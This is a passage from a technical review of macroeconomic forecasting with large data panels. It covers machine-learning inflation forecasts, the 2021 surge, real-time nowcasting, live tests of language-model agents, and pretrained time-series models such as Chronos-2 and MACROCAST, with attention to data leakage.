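Naghi, O'Neill and Zaharieva (2024), in *The benefits of forecasting inflation with machine learning*, repeated the test and confirmed its main results for the original sample. They also added many more learning methods, applied them to Canada and the United Kingdom, and extended the US sample to October 2022. In these wider tests, other methods were competitive with the forest and often more accurate. The forest did poorly in 2020–2022. Some forms of boosting forecast better in that period, as did a stochastic volatility model, which, like Stock and Watson's, lets the size of shocks change over time.

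The random forest's first-place ranking was therefore specific to the original setting, even though the calculation was sound. Medeiros and colleagues had checked several price indexes and subperiods, but all came from one country and from years without an inflation surge.

Beck and Wolf (2026), in *Forecasting inflation with the hedged random forest*, tried to repair the forest instead of replacing it. They extended the design to March 2025 with 111 series and 464 predictors, and forecast six measures of US and Swiss inflation. An ordinary forest gives every tree the same weight. Theirs chooses the weights $w$ to minimise the estimated squared error of the combined forecast,

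$$(w'\hat\mu)^2 + w'\hat\Sigma w,$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ are the estimated means and covariances of the trees' errors. The weights must sum to 1 and their absolute values to at most 2, so some can be negative. Suppose one group of trees predicts 2% inflation and another predicts 3%. An equal average gives 2.5%, but weights of −0.5 and 1.5 give 3.5%, a figure outside the range of the trees themselves.

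This forest consistently beat the ordinary one. Its estimates also put more weight on recent errors, with the weight halving roughly every four months. The improvement may therefore come partly from adapting faster after recent errors, which doesn't require a large panel.

Beck and Wolf also found that forecasting each month's price change and combining the results was more accurate than forecasting year-over-year inflation directly. The earlier finding that a single model was better for price indexes at 6 to 12 months involved a different target, so the two results need not conflict. Year-over-year inflation three months from now includes nine months of price changes that are already known. The monthly method uses those figures exactly, while the direct method has to estimate their effect from a panel with only four lags.

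Another test on FRED-MD suggests that the nonlinearity useful for forecasting inflation is a change in inflation's own dynamics. *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest* (2020) uses a random forest to estimate how the coefficients of a small linear equation change over time. Simpler forests did well for most targets but not for inflation, whereas every version with changing coefficients forecast inflation well. In this approach, the panel helps to identify when inflation's behaviour changes, and the forecast can come from a few variables.

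There is little evidence from other countries on how the number of inputs affects forecasts. *What does machine learning say about the drivers of inflation?* (2022) covers 20 advanced economies since 2000 and finds that a forest performs well even with a small standard set of indicators. This shows that a forest can be useful without a large panel, but not how much a large panel would add. *Inflation in Croatia* compares ten models on four sets of inputs: inflation's own lags, conventional indicators, unconventional indicators such as Google searches, and a combination. No model was consistently best across these settings, and tree-based methods did best only under certain conditions.

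### The 2021 surge

In 2021, US consumer prices rose at an average annualised monthly rate of 6.93%, which almost no forecaster expected. *Who Saw It Coming?* tests whether a large panel could have given a warning. It uses the FRED-MD dataset as it stood in January 2021 to forecast all twelve months of the year, with no later data. Ridge, lasso, elastic net (a mixture of the two), a random forest and a neural network with three layers of 400 units each use the panel, its factors and several lags. The paper estimates a separate model for each horizon and chooses its settings by cross-validation that respects the order of time.

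| Forecast with data to December 2020 | Average inflation for 2021 |
|---|---|
| Average of the five data-rich learners | 3.00% |
| ARMA(1,1), estimated on 1960–2020 | 3.52% |
| Autoregression that switches between two regimes | 3.29% |
| Autoregression with drifting coefficients | 1.73% |
| ARMA(1,1), estimated on 1973–1980 only | 6.19% |
| ARMA(1,1), corrected by its errors in 1978–79 | 6.83% |
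| ARMA(1,1), weighted towards months with similar oil-price growth | 7.82% |
| Actual | 6.93% |

The learners' average forecast fell from 4.65% for January to 2.07% for December, while actual inflation rose from 2.94% to 8.26%. The 3.00% is an average, so it doesn't show whether one of the five came closer. Re-estimating the models each month during 2021 did not help much either. The learners reacted from May onwards, but only at short horizons, and still predicted a quick return to pre-pandemic inflation.

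A simple ARMA model did far better when it was estimated only on data from 1973 to 1980. Its forecasts move towards a long-run level of $\alpha/(1-\rho)$, where $\alpha$ is the intercept and $\rho$ the persistence. The estimates are 0.49 and 0.86 on the full sample, which give a level of 3.5%, and 0.83 and 0.90 on 1973–1980 alone, which give 8.3%. Those years make up only 13% of the full sample, so the calmer decades dominate the estimates. The paper concludes that the failure came more from the composition of the sample than from the choice between linear and nonlinear models.

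A larger panel does not solve this problem, because all 126 series cover the same two large oil shocks of the 1970s. More series also create more possible explanations. If each series were independent and equally likely to be above or below its median before each shock, about 63 of the 126 would be on the same side before both shocks by chance. With a third shock, about 32 would be on the same side before all three.

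The paper dealt with this shortage of cases by choosing the 1970s as the comparison, citing the rising oil prices, supply disruptions and loose monetary policy visible in December 2020. The result does not depend on a single window, since 34 of 56 alternative windows gave forecasts between 5.5% and 8.5%. The correction based on past errors is more sensitive to the choice of period. Errors from 1974 or 1975, when a recession brought inflation down, would have given negative forecasts for 2021.

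The paper also tested its methods on 1979, using the first oil shock for comparison. Inflation that year was 12.45%, while the ordinary ARMA forecast was 8.00%. Re-estimating on 1973–1975 raised the forecast to 9.08%, and correcting with errors from 1973 raised it to 12.92%. Weighting by oil-price growth lowered it to 7.71%, which was worse than no adjustment. Inflation surged in both 1979 and 2021, so the tests can't show how often the approach would raise a false alarm. In 2010, when oil prices had rebounded and monetary policy was very loose, an analogy with the 1970s would probably have predicted a surge, but none occurred.

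In an experiment in the same paper, Claude and ChatGPT received identical FRED-MD data from January 2021, with instructions to forecast inflation either as an economist active since the early 1970s or as one whose career began in the mid-2000s. Forecasts for 2021 averaged 3.87% in the first role and 2.42% in the second. Both models had been trained on text written after 2021, so the levels are unreliable, and mentioning the 1970s may have led them to draw more on that text. Even so, the same data supported quite different forecasts, which illustrates how little the panel settled the question.

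The best result for a large panel comes from *Deep-$\pi^*$*, whose neural network used 122 FRED-MD series. In early 2021, its forward-looking version predicted inflation close to 4% over the next year. Professional forecasters expected 2.2%, and actual inflation was 7.3%. When re-estimated every month from December 2020 to November 2023, the model beat the random walk and Stock and Watson's trend model but was about as accurate as an autoregression. Its density forecasts for the year ahead were the most accurate.

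The network had two designs, which explained the same rise in trend inflation differently. One attributed most of it to real activity and employment, and the other mainly to the surge in money and credit in 2020. The two designs' forecasts did not differ significantly in accuracy, so the data could not show which explanation was right.

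## Forecasts made with the data available at the time

Most pseudo-out-of-sample tests use today's figures, which forecasters did not have at the time. Statistical agencies publish their series weeks or months after the period they cover and later revise many of them. The test of whether a large panel could have warned of the 2021 inflation surge instead used FRED-MD as it stood in January 2021.

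### What a forecaster has on a given day

On 28 February 2021, someone estimating US growth for January to March had February's consumer sentiment but lacked December's manufacturing and trade sales. The table gives the latest available observation of six series at three month-ends, following the release calendar in *Real-Time GDP Nowcasting in a Data-Rich Mixed-Frequency Environment* (Karagiannakis, 2025).

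| Series | 31 January 2021 | 28 February 2021 | 31 March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer sentiment | January | February | March |
| Unemployment rate | December | January | February |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | November | November | December |
| Business-sector output | third quarter | fourth quarter | fourth quarter |
| GDP, third estimate | third quarter | third quarter | fourth quarter |
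| Household net worth | third quarter | third quarter | third quarter |

The series in the panel end at different dates, which economists call the ragged edge. A test that used data through February for every series would include three months of sales figures that forecasters did not yet have.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes three estimates of GDP for each quarter, about one, two and three months after the quarter ends. Karagiannakis's calendar matches the third estimate, so it treats GDP as unavailable for about two months after the first estimate came out. For example, forecasters had a first estimate for the fourth quarter in late January.

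Dropping the incomplete months at the ragged edge would discard the most recent information, so forecasters usually shift each series to line up the latest values, or fill the gaps with forecasts. The Atlanta Fed fills the gaps with forecasts in GDPNow, its model of current-quarter GDP growth.

### Delays help large panels and revisions hurt them

Publication delays make the target's own past less useful, which favours large panels. An autoregression for GDP uses only data from past quarters, while surveys, financial prices and job figures provide information about the current one.

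Tests on revised data can overstate how accurate forecasts would have been at the time. Suppose a predictor with variance 1 explains 25% of the target's variance in revised data, and its first release equals the revised figure plus independent noise with variance 0.25. A forecaster who estimates the equation on revised history and then inserts the first release explains 18.75% of the target's variance. Estimating on first releases throughout raises this to 20%, which is still below the 25% found in a test on revised data.

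Factors reduce this problem. If 20 such series have independent revisions, the noise in their average has a variance of only 0.0125. But averaging does not remove revisions that affect many series at once, for example when an agency corrects all its employment figures against a more complete count.

The outcome being forecast also has several versions. Carriero and colleagues scored their forecasts against the FRED-MD vintage published about six months after each target date. First releases are noisy, and the latest figures include revisions that no forecaster was trying to predict. The panel grew from 112 series in the August 1999 vintage to 126 in the December 2024 vintage, so they added each series when it first appeared.

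In 2009, Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright published one of the first large forecast comparisons to use data as they stood at the time. They collected many series as available when Federal Reserve staff prepared each of their regular forecasts, then compared the staff forecasts with those from large-dataset methods and simple univariate models. For inflation, the best large-dataset methods beat the univariate models, but the staff forecasts beat both.

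For growth, by contrast, neither the staff nor the large-dataset methods forecast much better than an autoregression once Faust and Wright allowed for the staff's much greater knowledge of the current quarter. If this result is general, large datasets help with GDP mostly by improving estimates of the current quarter.

### How a factor model updates its estimate of the current quarter

Economists call a forecast of the current or just-finished quarter a nowcast. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes one every week. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) describes the current version, a dynamic factor model of 35 monthly and quarterly series starting in 1985. This panel is far smaller than FRED-MD.

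A dynamic factor model is a factor model with an added equation for how the factors change over time, so it can predict every missing entry in the panel. The New York version has a global factor that affects every series, other factors for surveys, the labor market and nominal variables, and a slow-moving trend for growth.

To combine monthly and quarterly data, the model treats GDP growth in a quarter as a weighted sum of unobserved monthly growth rates:

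$$y^{Q}_t = \tfrac{1}{9}\left(y_t + 2y_{t-1} + 3y_{t-2} + 2y_{t-3} + y_{t-4}\right).$$

For the first quarter, the weights are 1/9 on March, 2/9 on February, 3/9 on January, 2/9 on December and 1/9 on November. A third of the weight is on months that ended before the quarter began, which helps explain why forecasting the current quarter is much easier than forecasting the next one.

When agencies publish new figures, the model compares each one with its own prediction:

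$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + \sum_j w_j\,(x_j - \hat x_j).$$

Here $x_j$ is the published figure, $\hat x_j$ is the prediction and $w_j$ is the weight of that series. The estimate changes only in response to the difference between the figure and its prediction, so a bad figure raises the estimate if it is less bad than predicted.

The weight on a new release depends on how uncertain the model's current estimate is, so an early series can move the nowcast more than a later one of the same quality. Suppose the model's estimate of an activity factor is 0, with variance 1, and a survey measures that factor with noise of variance 1. The weight on the survey is 1/(1+1), or 0.5. If the survey comes in at 0.8, the factor estimate rises to 0.4 and its variance falls to 0.5. If GDP growth responds by two points per unit of the factor, the nowcast rises by 0.8 points. A payroll figure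 that is equally noisy but arrives a week later gets a weight of 0.5/(0.5+1), or a third.

Timeliness matters in practice too. In 2014–2019, surveys accounted for about a fifth of the movement in the reconstructed New York nowcast, more than any other category. Revisions to old data accounted for about a tenth.

### The central banks' record

The New York Fed launched its nowcast in 2016, suspended it in September 2021 because the model could not handle pandemic data, and relaunched it two years later. To evaluate the new model, Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed the estimates it would have produced each week since 2006, using the data as they stood at the time. The table gives the RMSFE in percentage points of annualised growth, calculated from their mean squared errors.

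| Model, period and outcome | 8 weeks before first GDP estimate | 4 weeks before | Day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, 2006–2019, first estimate | 1.48 | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| New model, 2006–2019, third estimate | 1.79 | 1.55 | 1.45 |
| Old model, 2006–2019, first estimate | 1.48 | 1.18 | 1.22 |
| New model, late 2020 to early 2023, first estimate | 2.83 | 2.55 | 2.77 |

Before the pandemic, eight weeks of incoming data reduced the new model's error by 23%. Afterwards, the incoming data hardly reduced it, and the final estimates were worse than those made a month earlier. Three quarters between mid-2021 and early 2022 accounted for about 74% of the later period's squared error. The worst was the first quarter of 2022, when the model estimated growth of 4.1% and the BEA first reported a fall of 1.4%.

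Scoring the same nowcasts against the third estimate instead of the first raised the error by more than 25%. In a single quarter, however, the error can be smaller against the third estimate. For early 2023, the nowcast was 1.9%, the first estimate was 1.1% and the third was 2.0%, so the nowcast missed the first estimate by 0.8 percentage points and the third by 0.1.

According to Higgins (2025), in *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times*, the Atlanta Fed has stored GDPNow's forecasts as it made them since August 2011, so they do not need to be reconstructed. GDPNow follows the BEA's accounting by using bridge equations to estimate each component of GDP from the monthly source data that the BEA uses for it.

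The Atlanta Fed reports an average absolute error of 0.82 points and an RMSFE of 1.22 for its final forecasts from the third quarter of 2011 to the third quarter of 2022. The reconstructed New York model's errors from 2020 on are so large that its RMSFE over those 45 quarters would have been at least 2.0 even if all its earlier nowcasts had been perfect. Just before GDP was published, knowing which data enter its calculation probably helped more than a summary of general economic conditions.

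GDPNow did not clearly beat human forecasters. The Atlanta Fed (2022) compared it with the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists and found that both had average absolute errors of about 0.5 percentage points in the five and a half years before the pandemic. From the start of the pandemic until early 2022, the errors were 1.9 points for GDPNow and 1.7 for the economists.

### Machine learning on delayed data

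Karagiannakis forecast US GDP growth from 2003 to early 2021 with more than 70 versions of 13 classes of machine-learning model. The 257 predictors came from FRED-MD and its quarterly counterpart, and every model used a moving window of about 33 years. The models forecast the current quarter and the next four, using data available on the last day of that quarter. The table gives errors relative to a first-order autoregression.

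| Method | Current quarter, RMSFE | Next quarter, RMSFE | Two quarters ahead, RMSFE | Current quarter, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Two factors from preselected series, linear | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Boosted linear regressions on factors | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Ridge on series and factors | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Random forest on series and factors | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
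| Recurrent neural network on series and factors | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The autoregression is a weak benchmark here, since predicting the average growth rate of the past 33 years gives an error 26% lower. The best model's RMSFE was 19% lower than that constant forecast's for the current quarter, 2% lower for the next and no lower for the one after. Almost no forecast beat the autoregression at three and four quarters ahead. Faust and Wright also found that the advantage of more information lies in the current quarter.

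The best method was boosting with small linear regressions in place of trees, but an ordinary diffusion-index forecast with preselected series was nearly as accurate. Of the 20 best versions by average RMSFE, 14 used only factors, and random forests and boosted trees ranked in the last two places. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found larger gains from nonlinearity, but mostly in monthly data and at horizons of nine months or more. A flexible model is at a disadvantage with only about 130 quarters to learn from.

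Individual series became more useful when Karagiannakis updated the forecasts every month. With monthly updates, 10 of the 20 best versions used only factors. The most accurate estimate of the current quarter came from averaging many small regressions on a panel that kept the monthly values separate. Part of the panel's gain over the autoregression is artificial, because the late GDP dates used in this exercise left the autoregression without a figure that real forecasters had.

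Karagiannakis also applied the release delays to data downloaded in April 2021. The test therefore accounts for recent values that had not yet been released, but not for later revisions, so the predictors probably look somewhat better than they were at the time.

In 2023, Menzie Chinn, Baptiste Meunier and Sebastian Stumpner used a similar combination to forecast world trade. They selected the series that best predict trade, extracted factors from them, and then gave the factors to a machine-learning method. Both the selection and the factors improved accuracy. The most accurate methods in the last step were built from linear regressions and outperformed ordinary random forests and boosted trees, as in Karagiannakis's results for GDP.

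A very small set of timely data can be enough for a good forecast. In *Comparing Out-of-Sample Performance of Machine Learning Methods...*, Chu and Qureshi (2021) compared three sets of predictors: 224 quarterly series, nine strong predictors, and those nine plus an index of business conditions. At short and medium horizons, forests and boosted trees often did better with the large set than with the nine. But simple models using the nine predictors and the index could beat every machine-learning method using the large set.

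Their result shows why vintages matter. The index combines six indicators, including GDP, and they used a dataset from January 2021. Unless they took the index from archived copies, its past values would reflect GDP figures published after the forecast date.

### Attention models with monthly and daily data

Newer models use attention to combine data of different frequencies. Attention computes a weighted average of past information, with larger weights on the parts most relevant to the present. The model in *Macro-Aware Time Series Forecasting via Hierarchical Mixed-Frequency Attention Models* (Oliveira, Wood and colleagues, 2026) compares the current month's economic conditions with those of earlier months, applies the resulting weights to daily market data, and then sets positions in 55 futures contracts.

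They prepared FRED-MD vintages both as raw series and as principal components. Comparing the two could have shown whether such a model needs factors, but all their reported results use the components.

Their other comparisons are still informative. In a momentum strategy over 2005–2024, a recurrent network with market data alone had a Sharpe ratio of 1.19 before trading costs. Appending five principal components to its inputs cut the ratio to 0.06, while the attention model reached 1.99 with the same components. Shuffling the components in time lowered the attention model's ratio to 0.81. The components therefore helped or hurt depending on how the network received them. But a Sharpe ratio measures trading performance and is weak evidence of how accurately a model would forecast employment or prices.

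Brini and Seregina (2026), in *A Nonlinear Target-Factor Model with Attention Mechanism for Mixed-Frequency Data*, forecast economic series with a model that reweights both months and variables before extracting factors. The model beat linear benchmarks in simulations with nonlinear relationships, but for 13 quarterly US series, predicted from a panel of 48, they describe it only as competitive with established methods.

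### What the pandemic does to the rankings

US GDP fell about 9% in the second quarter of 2020, an annual rate of about 31%. Like the unemployment spike of April 2020, one or two such quarters can outweigh all the others under squared error, but they have much less influence under absolute error.

Karagiannakis kept 2020 in the sample, and the rankings depended considerably on the error measure. Only one random forest was among the 20 best versions by root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE), in 20th place, compared with five by absolute error. Switching from RMSFE to absolute error also moved the constant-growth forecast up from 44th to 21st, and moved a large Bayesian vector autoregression that lets the size of shocks change down from 22nd to 43rd. A few very large errors probably explain most of the random forests' poor results by RMSFE.

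Almuzara and colleagues left the second and third quarters of 2020 out of their overall average, which gives a mean squared error of 2.7. Including them would raise it to about 3.8. Both figures are valid, but the higher one depends heavily on the pandemic shock, while the lower one describes the model's accuracy in ordinary times.

Forests failed in the opposite way to linear models. A forest's forecast is an average of past outcomes, so one trained on data up to 2019 could not have predicted a fall larger than any in its sample. Philippe Goulet Coulombe, Massimiliano Marcellino and Dalibor Stevanovic examined this problem in 2021 with a new large UK dataset. They concluded that nonlinear machine learning was the most promising approach for the pandemic, but that trees and forests could extrapolate only if they included a linear part.

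A linear model can extrapolate too far. When the April 2020 job figures showed a loss of 20.2 million jobs, the New York Fed's reconstructed nowcast fell to an annual rate of −143.1%, according to its blog, Liberty Street Economics. That is impossible, since output cannot fall by more than 100%. Later data brought the nowcast back to −36.6%, against a first official estimate of −32.9%. The model's 68% uncertainty band was also much too narrow. By the end of the quarter it was 2.8 points wide, or about 1.4 points either side of an estimate that missed by 3.7.

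Even this reconstruction benefits from hindsight. Vintages keep later data out of a test, but a researcher can still design the model using what they have learned since. The new model has an extra factor that is active only from March to September 2020, and nobody in April 2020 could have known when to switch it off.

### Forecasts recorded before the outcome

Only a live test avoids hindsight completely. Live tests are essential for language models, which may have memorised past GDP and inflation figures from their training text. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a six-month test in which four language-model agents with web search estimated 16 US indicators every hour until each official release. The agents used 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

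On the main score, GPT-5 tied with the median forecast in Bloomberg's survey of economists, though results varied widely between indicators. Several agents were also competitive with Federal Reserve nowcasts of GDP and unemployment in simulated bets on the outcome. When the researchers let the agents continue for five days after a release, the agents' estimates jumped to the published figure, so a search tool would easily spoil a test on past data.

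The tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because the main score measures how well a forecast predicts the stock market's reaction to the release. It compares the squared error of that prediction, $SS_{\text{model}}$, with that of the economists' consensus, $SS_{\text{cons}}$:

$$\frac{SS_{\text{cons}} - SS_{\text{model}}}{SS_{\text{cons}} + SS_{\text{model}}}.$$

If surprises in the data explain 20% of the market's movement around a release, a perfect forecast of every indicator scores only 0.2/1.8, or 0.11, and the economists' consensus scores 0. A forecaster clearly better than the economists could therefore score nearly the same as they do, and six months of releases would not be enough to tell them apart.

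## Pretrained forecasting models and related series

Like the language-model agents in that live test, pretrained forecasting models have parameters fixed by earlier training, but they are trained on numbers instead of text. A developer trains one neural network on millions of series from many fields, and forecasters use it on new series without refitting it. Some of these models can take a group of related series as input, which gives forecasters another way to use a large panel but also creates another way for a test on past data to mislead.

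### Forecasting without fitting

A regression learns how a target behaves from that target's own few hundred months of history. A pretrained model is a fixed function,

$$(\hat y_{T+1},\dots,\hat y_{T+H}) = f_\theta(y_1,\dots,y_T),$$

whose parameters $\theta$ the developer chose in advance. During training, the developer takes a series, hides its last stretch, lets the network forecast it, and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the error, usually the pinball loss at several quantiles. After millions of repetitions the network has learned what tends to follow a spike, a seasonal cycle or a shift in level. A forecaster then only supplies the recent history. Developers call this zero-shot forecasting.

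Pretraining a forecasting model on other series avoids most of the estimation error that a short history causes, but those series may behave differently from the target. Pretraining plays the same role as the prior in the large Bayesian vector autoregression of Bańbura and colleagues, except that the prior guess comes from other series instead of from the economist.

### How Chronos-2 uses other series

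Many pretrained models forecast each series separately. Chronos-2, a model from Amazon with 120 million parameters, can forecast a group of series together. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, describe how it works:

1. It standardises each series and applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, which compresses extreme values. A month 20 standard deviations from the mean, like some in April 2020, becomes 3.7.
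2. It cuts each series into patches of 16 consecutive values and turns each patch into a vector, so 240 months become 15 patches. It marks missing values, so the forecaster doesn't have to fill in the ragged edge.
3. A time-attention layer updates each patch using the other patches of the same series.
4. A group-attention layer updates each patch using the patches of the other series for the same 16 months.
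5. After many alternations of these two layers, the network produces 21 quantiles for every future month.

Step 4 brings in the related series. In simplified form, the vector $h_i$ of series $i$ changes to

$$h_i + \sum_{j \in G} a_{ij}\,V h_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l \in G} \exp(s_{il})},$$

where $G$ is the group, $V$ is a fixed matrix, and the score $s_{ij}$ measures how relevant series $j$ is to series $i$. The network computes the scores from the data with other fixed matrices. In a group of three with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the forecaster puts each series in a group of its own, no information passes between series.

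Each series added to a regression requires a new coefficient, which adds estimation error. Chronos-2 doesn't estimate new coefficients when series are added, but during training it has to learn a general rule for distinguishing useful series from useless ones. All of its multivariate training data were synthetic. Ansari and colleagues generated single series and linked them in groups of 2 to 32 through random linear or nonlinear functions, some with delays.

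FRED-MD, with 126 series, is much larger than any of those groups, although Ansari and colleagues report benefits for up to roughly 256 series. They warn that grouping unrelated series can make forecasts worse and advise testing with and without grouping. By default, the software does not share information between separate series.

### What the other series add

Ansari and colleagues measured the effect of group attention by switching it off in the same model. Their main test was fev-bench, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks from fields such as energy, retail and economics. Of these tasks, 68 involve several series. The paper reports a win rate, which is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, and a skill score, which is its average percentage improvement over a naive forecast that repeats the value from the previous season.

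Using related series raised Chronos-2's win rate by 10.7 percentage points, to 88.8%, and its skill score by 4.1 points, to 35.5%. The skill scores imply that the typical error fell by about 6%. Without group attention, which lets it use the related series, Chronos-2 was about level with the best rival models, so most of its lead came from those series.

The gain is likely to be smaller for macroeconomic forecasts. In about 30 of the 100 tasks, the model also receives future values of some inputs, such as planned promotions or holidays. Such inputs can help a lot. In a separate test on German rivers, the median score for streamflow forecasts rose from 0.15 to 0.68 (1 is perfect) when Chronos-2 had weather data that included rainfall for the year it was forecasting. But nobody forecasting next year's employment knows next year's industrial production. Only four of the tasks use FRED-MD or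 its quarterly counterpart, so the average is weak evidence about macroeconomic forecasting.

In a case study, Ansari and colleagues forecast 110 components of the German consumer price index 3 and 12 months ahead, once a year from 2021 to 2025. When Chronos-2 forecast each component separately, it was about as accurate as standard automatic methods, including AutoARIMA, which picks an ARIMA model for each series. When it forecast related components together, such as all the food items, it beat AutoARIMA and exponential smoothing on most combinations of component and date, with p-values below 0.001. The paper shows the size of the gain only in a chart.

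Those p-values overstate the certainty. The 110 components and five dates give 550 pairs per horizon, but all the components went through the same inflation surge and slowdown, so the evidence is much closer to five observations than to 550. Because the test pooled closely related series, it also doesn't show that money growth or housing permits would help forecast food prices.

Das, Goyal and Yadav (2026), in *Multivariate Financial Forecasting using the Chronos Time Series Foundation Models*, found much larger gains for financial series, but some of them are hard to believe. They used Chronos-2 to forecast seven large technology stocks and Treasury yields at ten maturities, one and three months ahead, over 2000–2025. Forecasting the yields together lowered the average RMSFE from 0.187 to 0.042 percentage points (78%). For stocks the reduction was 21%.

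Adding the other yields cut the error for the ten-year yield from 0.218 to 0.034 points. The ten-year yield often moves by more than 0.034 points in a single day, so this is far too accurate for a forecast one to three months ahead. The seven-year yield was the hardest to forecast alone but among the easiest with the others, while the errors were larger at the shortest and longest maturities, three months and thirty years. Filling in each yield from its neighbours on the same day would produce this odd pattern. The most likely explanation is that the model received the other yields' values for the months it was forecasting, which Chronos-2 permits for inputs whose future values are known. This is an inference from the numbers, but it is enough reason to set the result aside. The stock forecasts came from the same procedure, so they are in doubt too.

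Das and colleagues also put stocks and yields into one group of 17 series. The forecasts were slightly worse than with separate groups, which fits the warning about unrelated series.

### Giving the model factors instead of raw series

The earlier experiments with nonlinear learners suggest compressing the panel before giving it to a flexible model. Jing, Jang and colleagues (2026), a team based mainly at Amazon, tried this with four pretrained models in *Forecasting with Factor-Augmented Time Series Foundation Models*. They used 155 daily supply-chain series, not macroeconomic data. The series cover about eight years and form a tree, with one total at the top and 139 detailed series at the bottom.

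They first fitted a dynamic factor model and extended its factors into the future. They then gave each pretrained model a target's history and the factors for past and future dates. Forecasts ran up to 298 days ahead from 17 starting dates. The table gives Chronos-2's average percentage error relative to its error with the target's history alone.

| Series and horizon | Event dates added | Event dates and related series added | Factors added |
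|---|---|---|---|
| Top two levels, up to 128 days | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Top two levels, beyond 128 days | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Lower levels, up to 128 days | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Lower levels, beyond 128 days | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The related series are those above the target in the tree, such as the total for a product group. Supplying them in raw form barely changed accuracy up to 128 days ahead and slightly reduced it beyond that. Supplying factors lowered the error by 26–28% for the top two levels and by 5–6% for the lower ones.

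Factors also helped two other pretrained models, TabPFN-TS and ApolloPFN. The fourth model, Moirai 1.0, forecast worse with any added inputs. It did benefit at the top two levels when Jing and colleagues used it to forecast the factor model's errors and added those forecasts to the factor model's own.

Unlike the principal components of a macroeconomic panel, these factors describe each series' trend, its yearly and weekly cycles, and the effect of special events, plus some of the same patterns from the series above it in the hierarchy. The event factor alone cut the error for the top levels by 23% up to 128 days ahead, most of the total gain, while the trend factors alone raised it by 8%. Most FRED-MD series are already seasonally adjusted and have nothing like a sales event, so a macroeconomic forecaster could not expect the same benefit.

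At the top levels, the factor model alone was about as accurate as Chronos-2 with factors for forecasts up to 128 days ahead (errors of 0.2439 and 0.2443). At the lower levels, where the factor model fitted badly, Chronos-2 with factors was much more accurate.

For the 139 detailed series, the factors of the single top series reduced Chronos-2's error by 5% up to 128 days ahead, as much as the factors from all four levels did. This is similar to the earlier finding that a few common factors can help as much as many.

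### Leakage from training data

A pseudo-out-of-sample test does not prevent hindsight when a model uses the same parameters for every date, as a pretrained model does. If its developers trained it in 2025 on data that included the 2008 recession, its "forecasts" for 2008 may draw on what happened. Carriero and colleagues call this temporal contamination. Even if the model has not memorised the target itself, it could have learned the shape of that recession from employment in a neighbouring country or a longer version of the same series.

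Economic data add a second kind of leakage, which Carriero and colleagues call revision bias, because a model trained on revised figures has learned from information that forecasters lacked at the time. They cite average absolute revisions to GDP growth of more than one percentage point at an annual rate.

Overlap between training and test data is common. A 2025 study by Meyer and colleagues, cited by Ebrahim and colleagues, found that only about 6% of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models had never appeared in any of the models' training data. An overlap of 0.1% could shift the average percentage error by 8 to 29 points. Chronos-2 was trained partly on 48,000 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, so its good score on M4 data in Ebrahim and colleagues' comparison is weak evidence of how it would do on new series.

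Switching group attention on and off in one model is less exposed to this problem, because both versions have the same parameters. But related series could still help the model recognise an episode from its training data. Leakage could therefore improve forecasts with related series more than forecasts without them, although Das and colleagues argue that it would have made the two equally good. They also argue that leakage would have made forecasts for the years before 2023 better than later ones. This does not follow, because some periods are harder to forecast, and percentage errors for short-term yields become very large when yields are close to zero, as they were for much of 2009–2021.

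Leakage is also a concern for BISTRO, a pretrained model that the Bank for International Settlements tuned on its own macroeconomic database and introduced in March 2026. Carriero and colleagues report that BISTRO correctly anticipated that the 2021 inflation surge would last, but they also place it among approaches that do not rule out both kinds of leakage. The result would be impressive only if nothing in the model's training reflected inflation from 2021 onward.

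### MACROCAST and the 123-series test

With MACROCAST, a small model presented in June 2026, Carriero and colleagues aimed to remove both kinds of leakage. The model has one million parameters and was first trained only on artificial data, about ten million series with trends, cycles, spikes and sudden breaks. This stage took roughly 28 hours on one graphics processor.

The second stage adapts the model to the economy separately at each forecast date. Carriero and colleagues use the FRED-MD vintage for that date to create 2,100 artificial panels of 400 months each. They simulate 300 from a factor model, 500 from Bayesian vector autoregressions and 400 from autoregressions for single series, all fitted to the vintage. They create the other 900 by joining blocks of months drawn at random from the vintage. Training on random slices of these panels takes nine minutes, so they could repeat it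 for every vintage.

A little hindsight remains because, as they note, the rules for transforming the series and the list of excluded series reflect the full revised sample.

The test that produced the payroll and federal funds comparison covered 123 series from 1999 to 2024. The table gives the median RMSFE relative to a first-order autoregression.

| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
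|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACROCAST | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| Moirai 2, small version | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 1.003 |
| Factor model | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |

All the gains are small, and MACROCAST's lead over Chronos-2 at one month is 0.6%. The models differ more clearly in how many series they forecast better than the autoregression. MACROCAST beat it for 86% of the series one month ahead and about 75% twelve months ahead, compared with 53% and 17% for the Bayesian vector autoregression.

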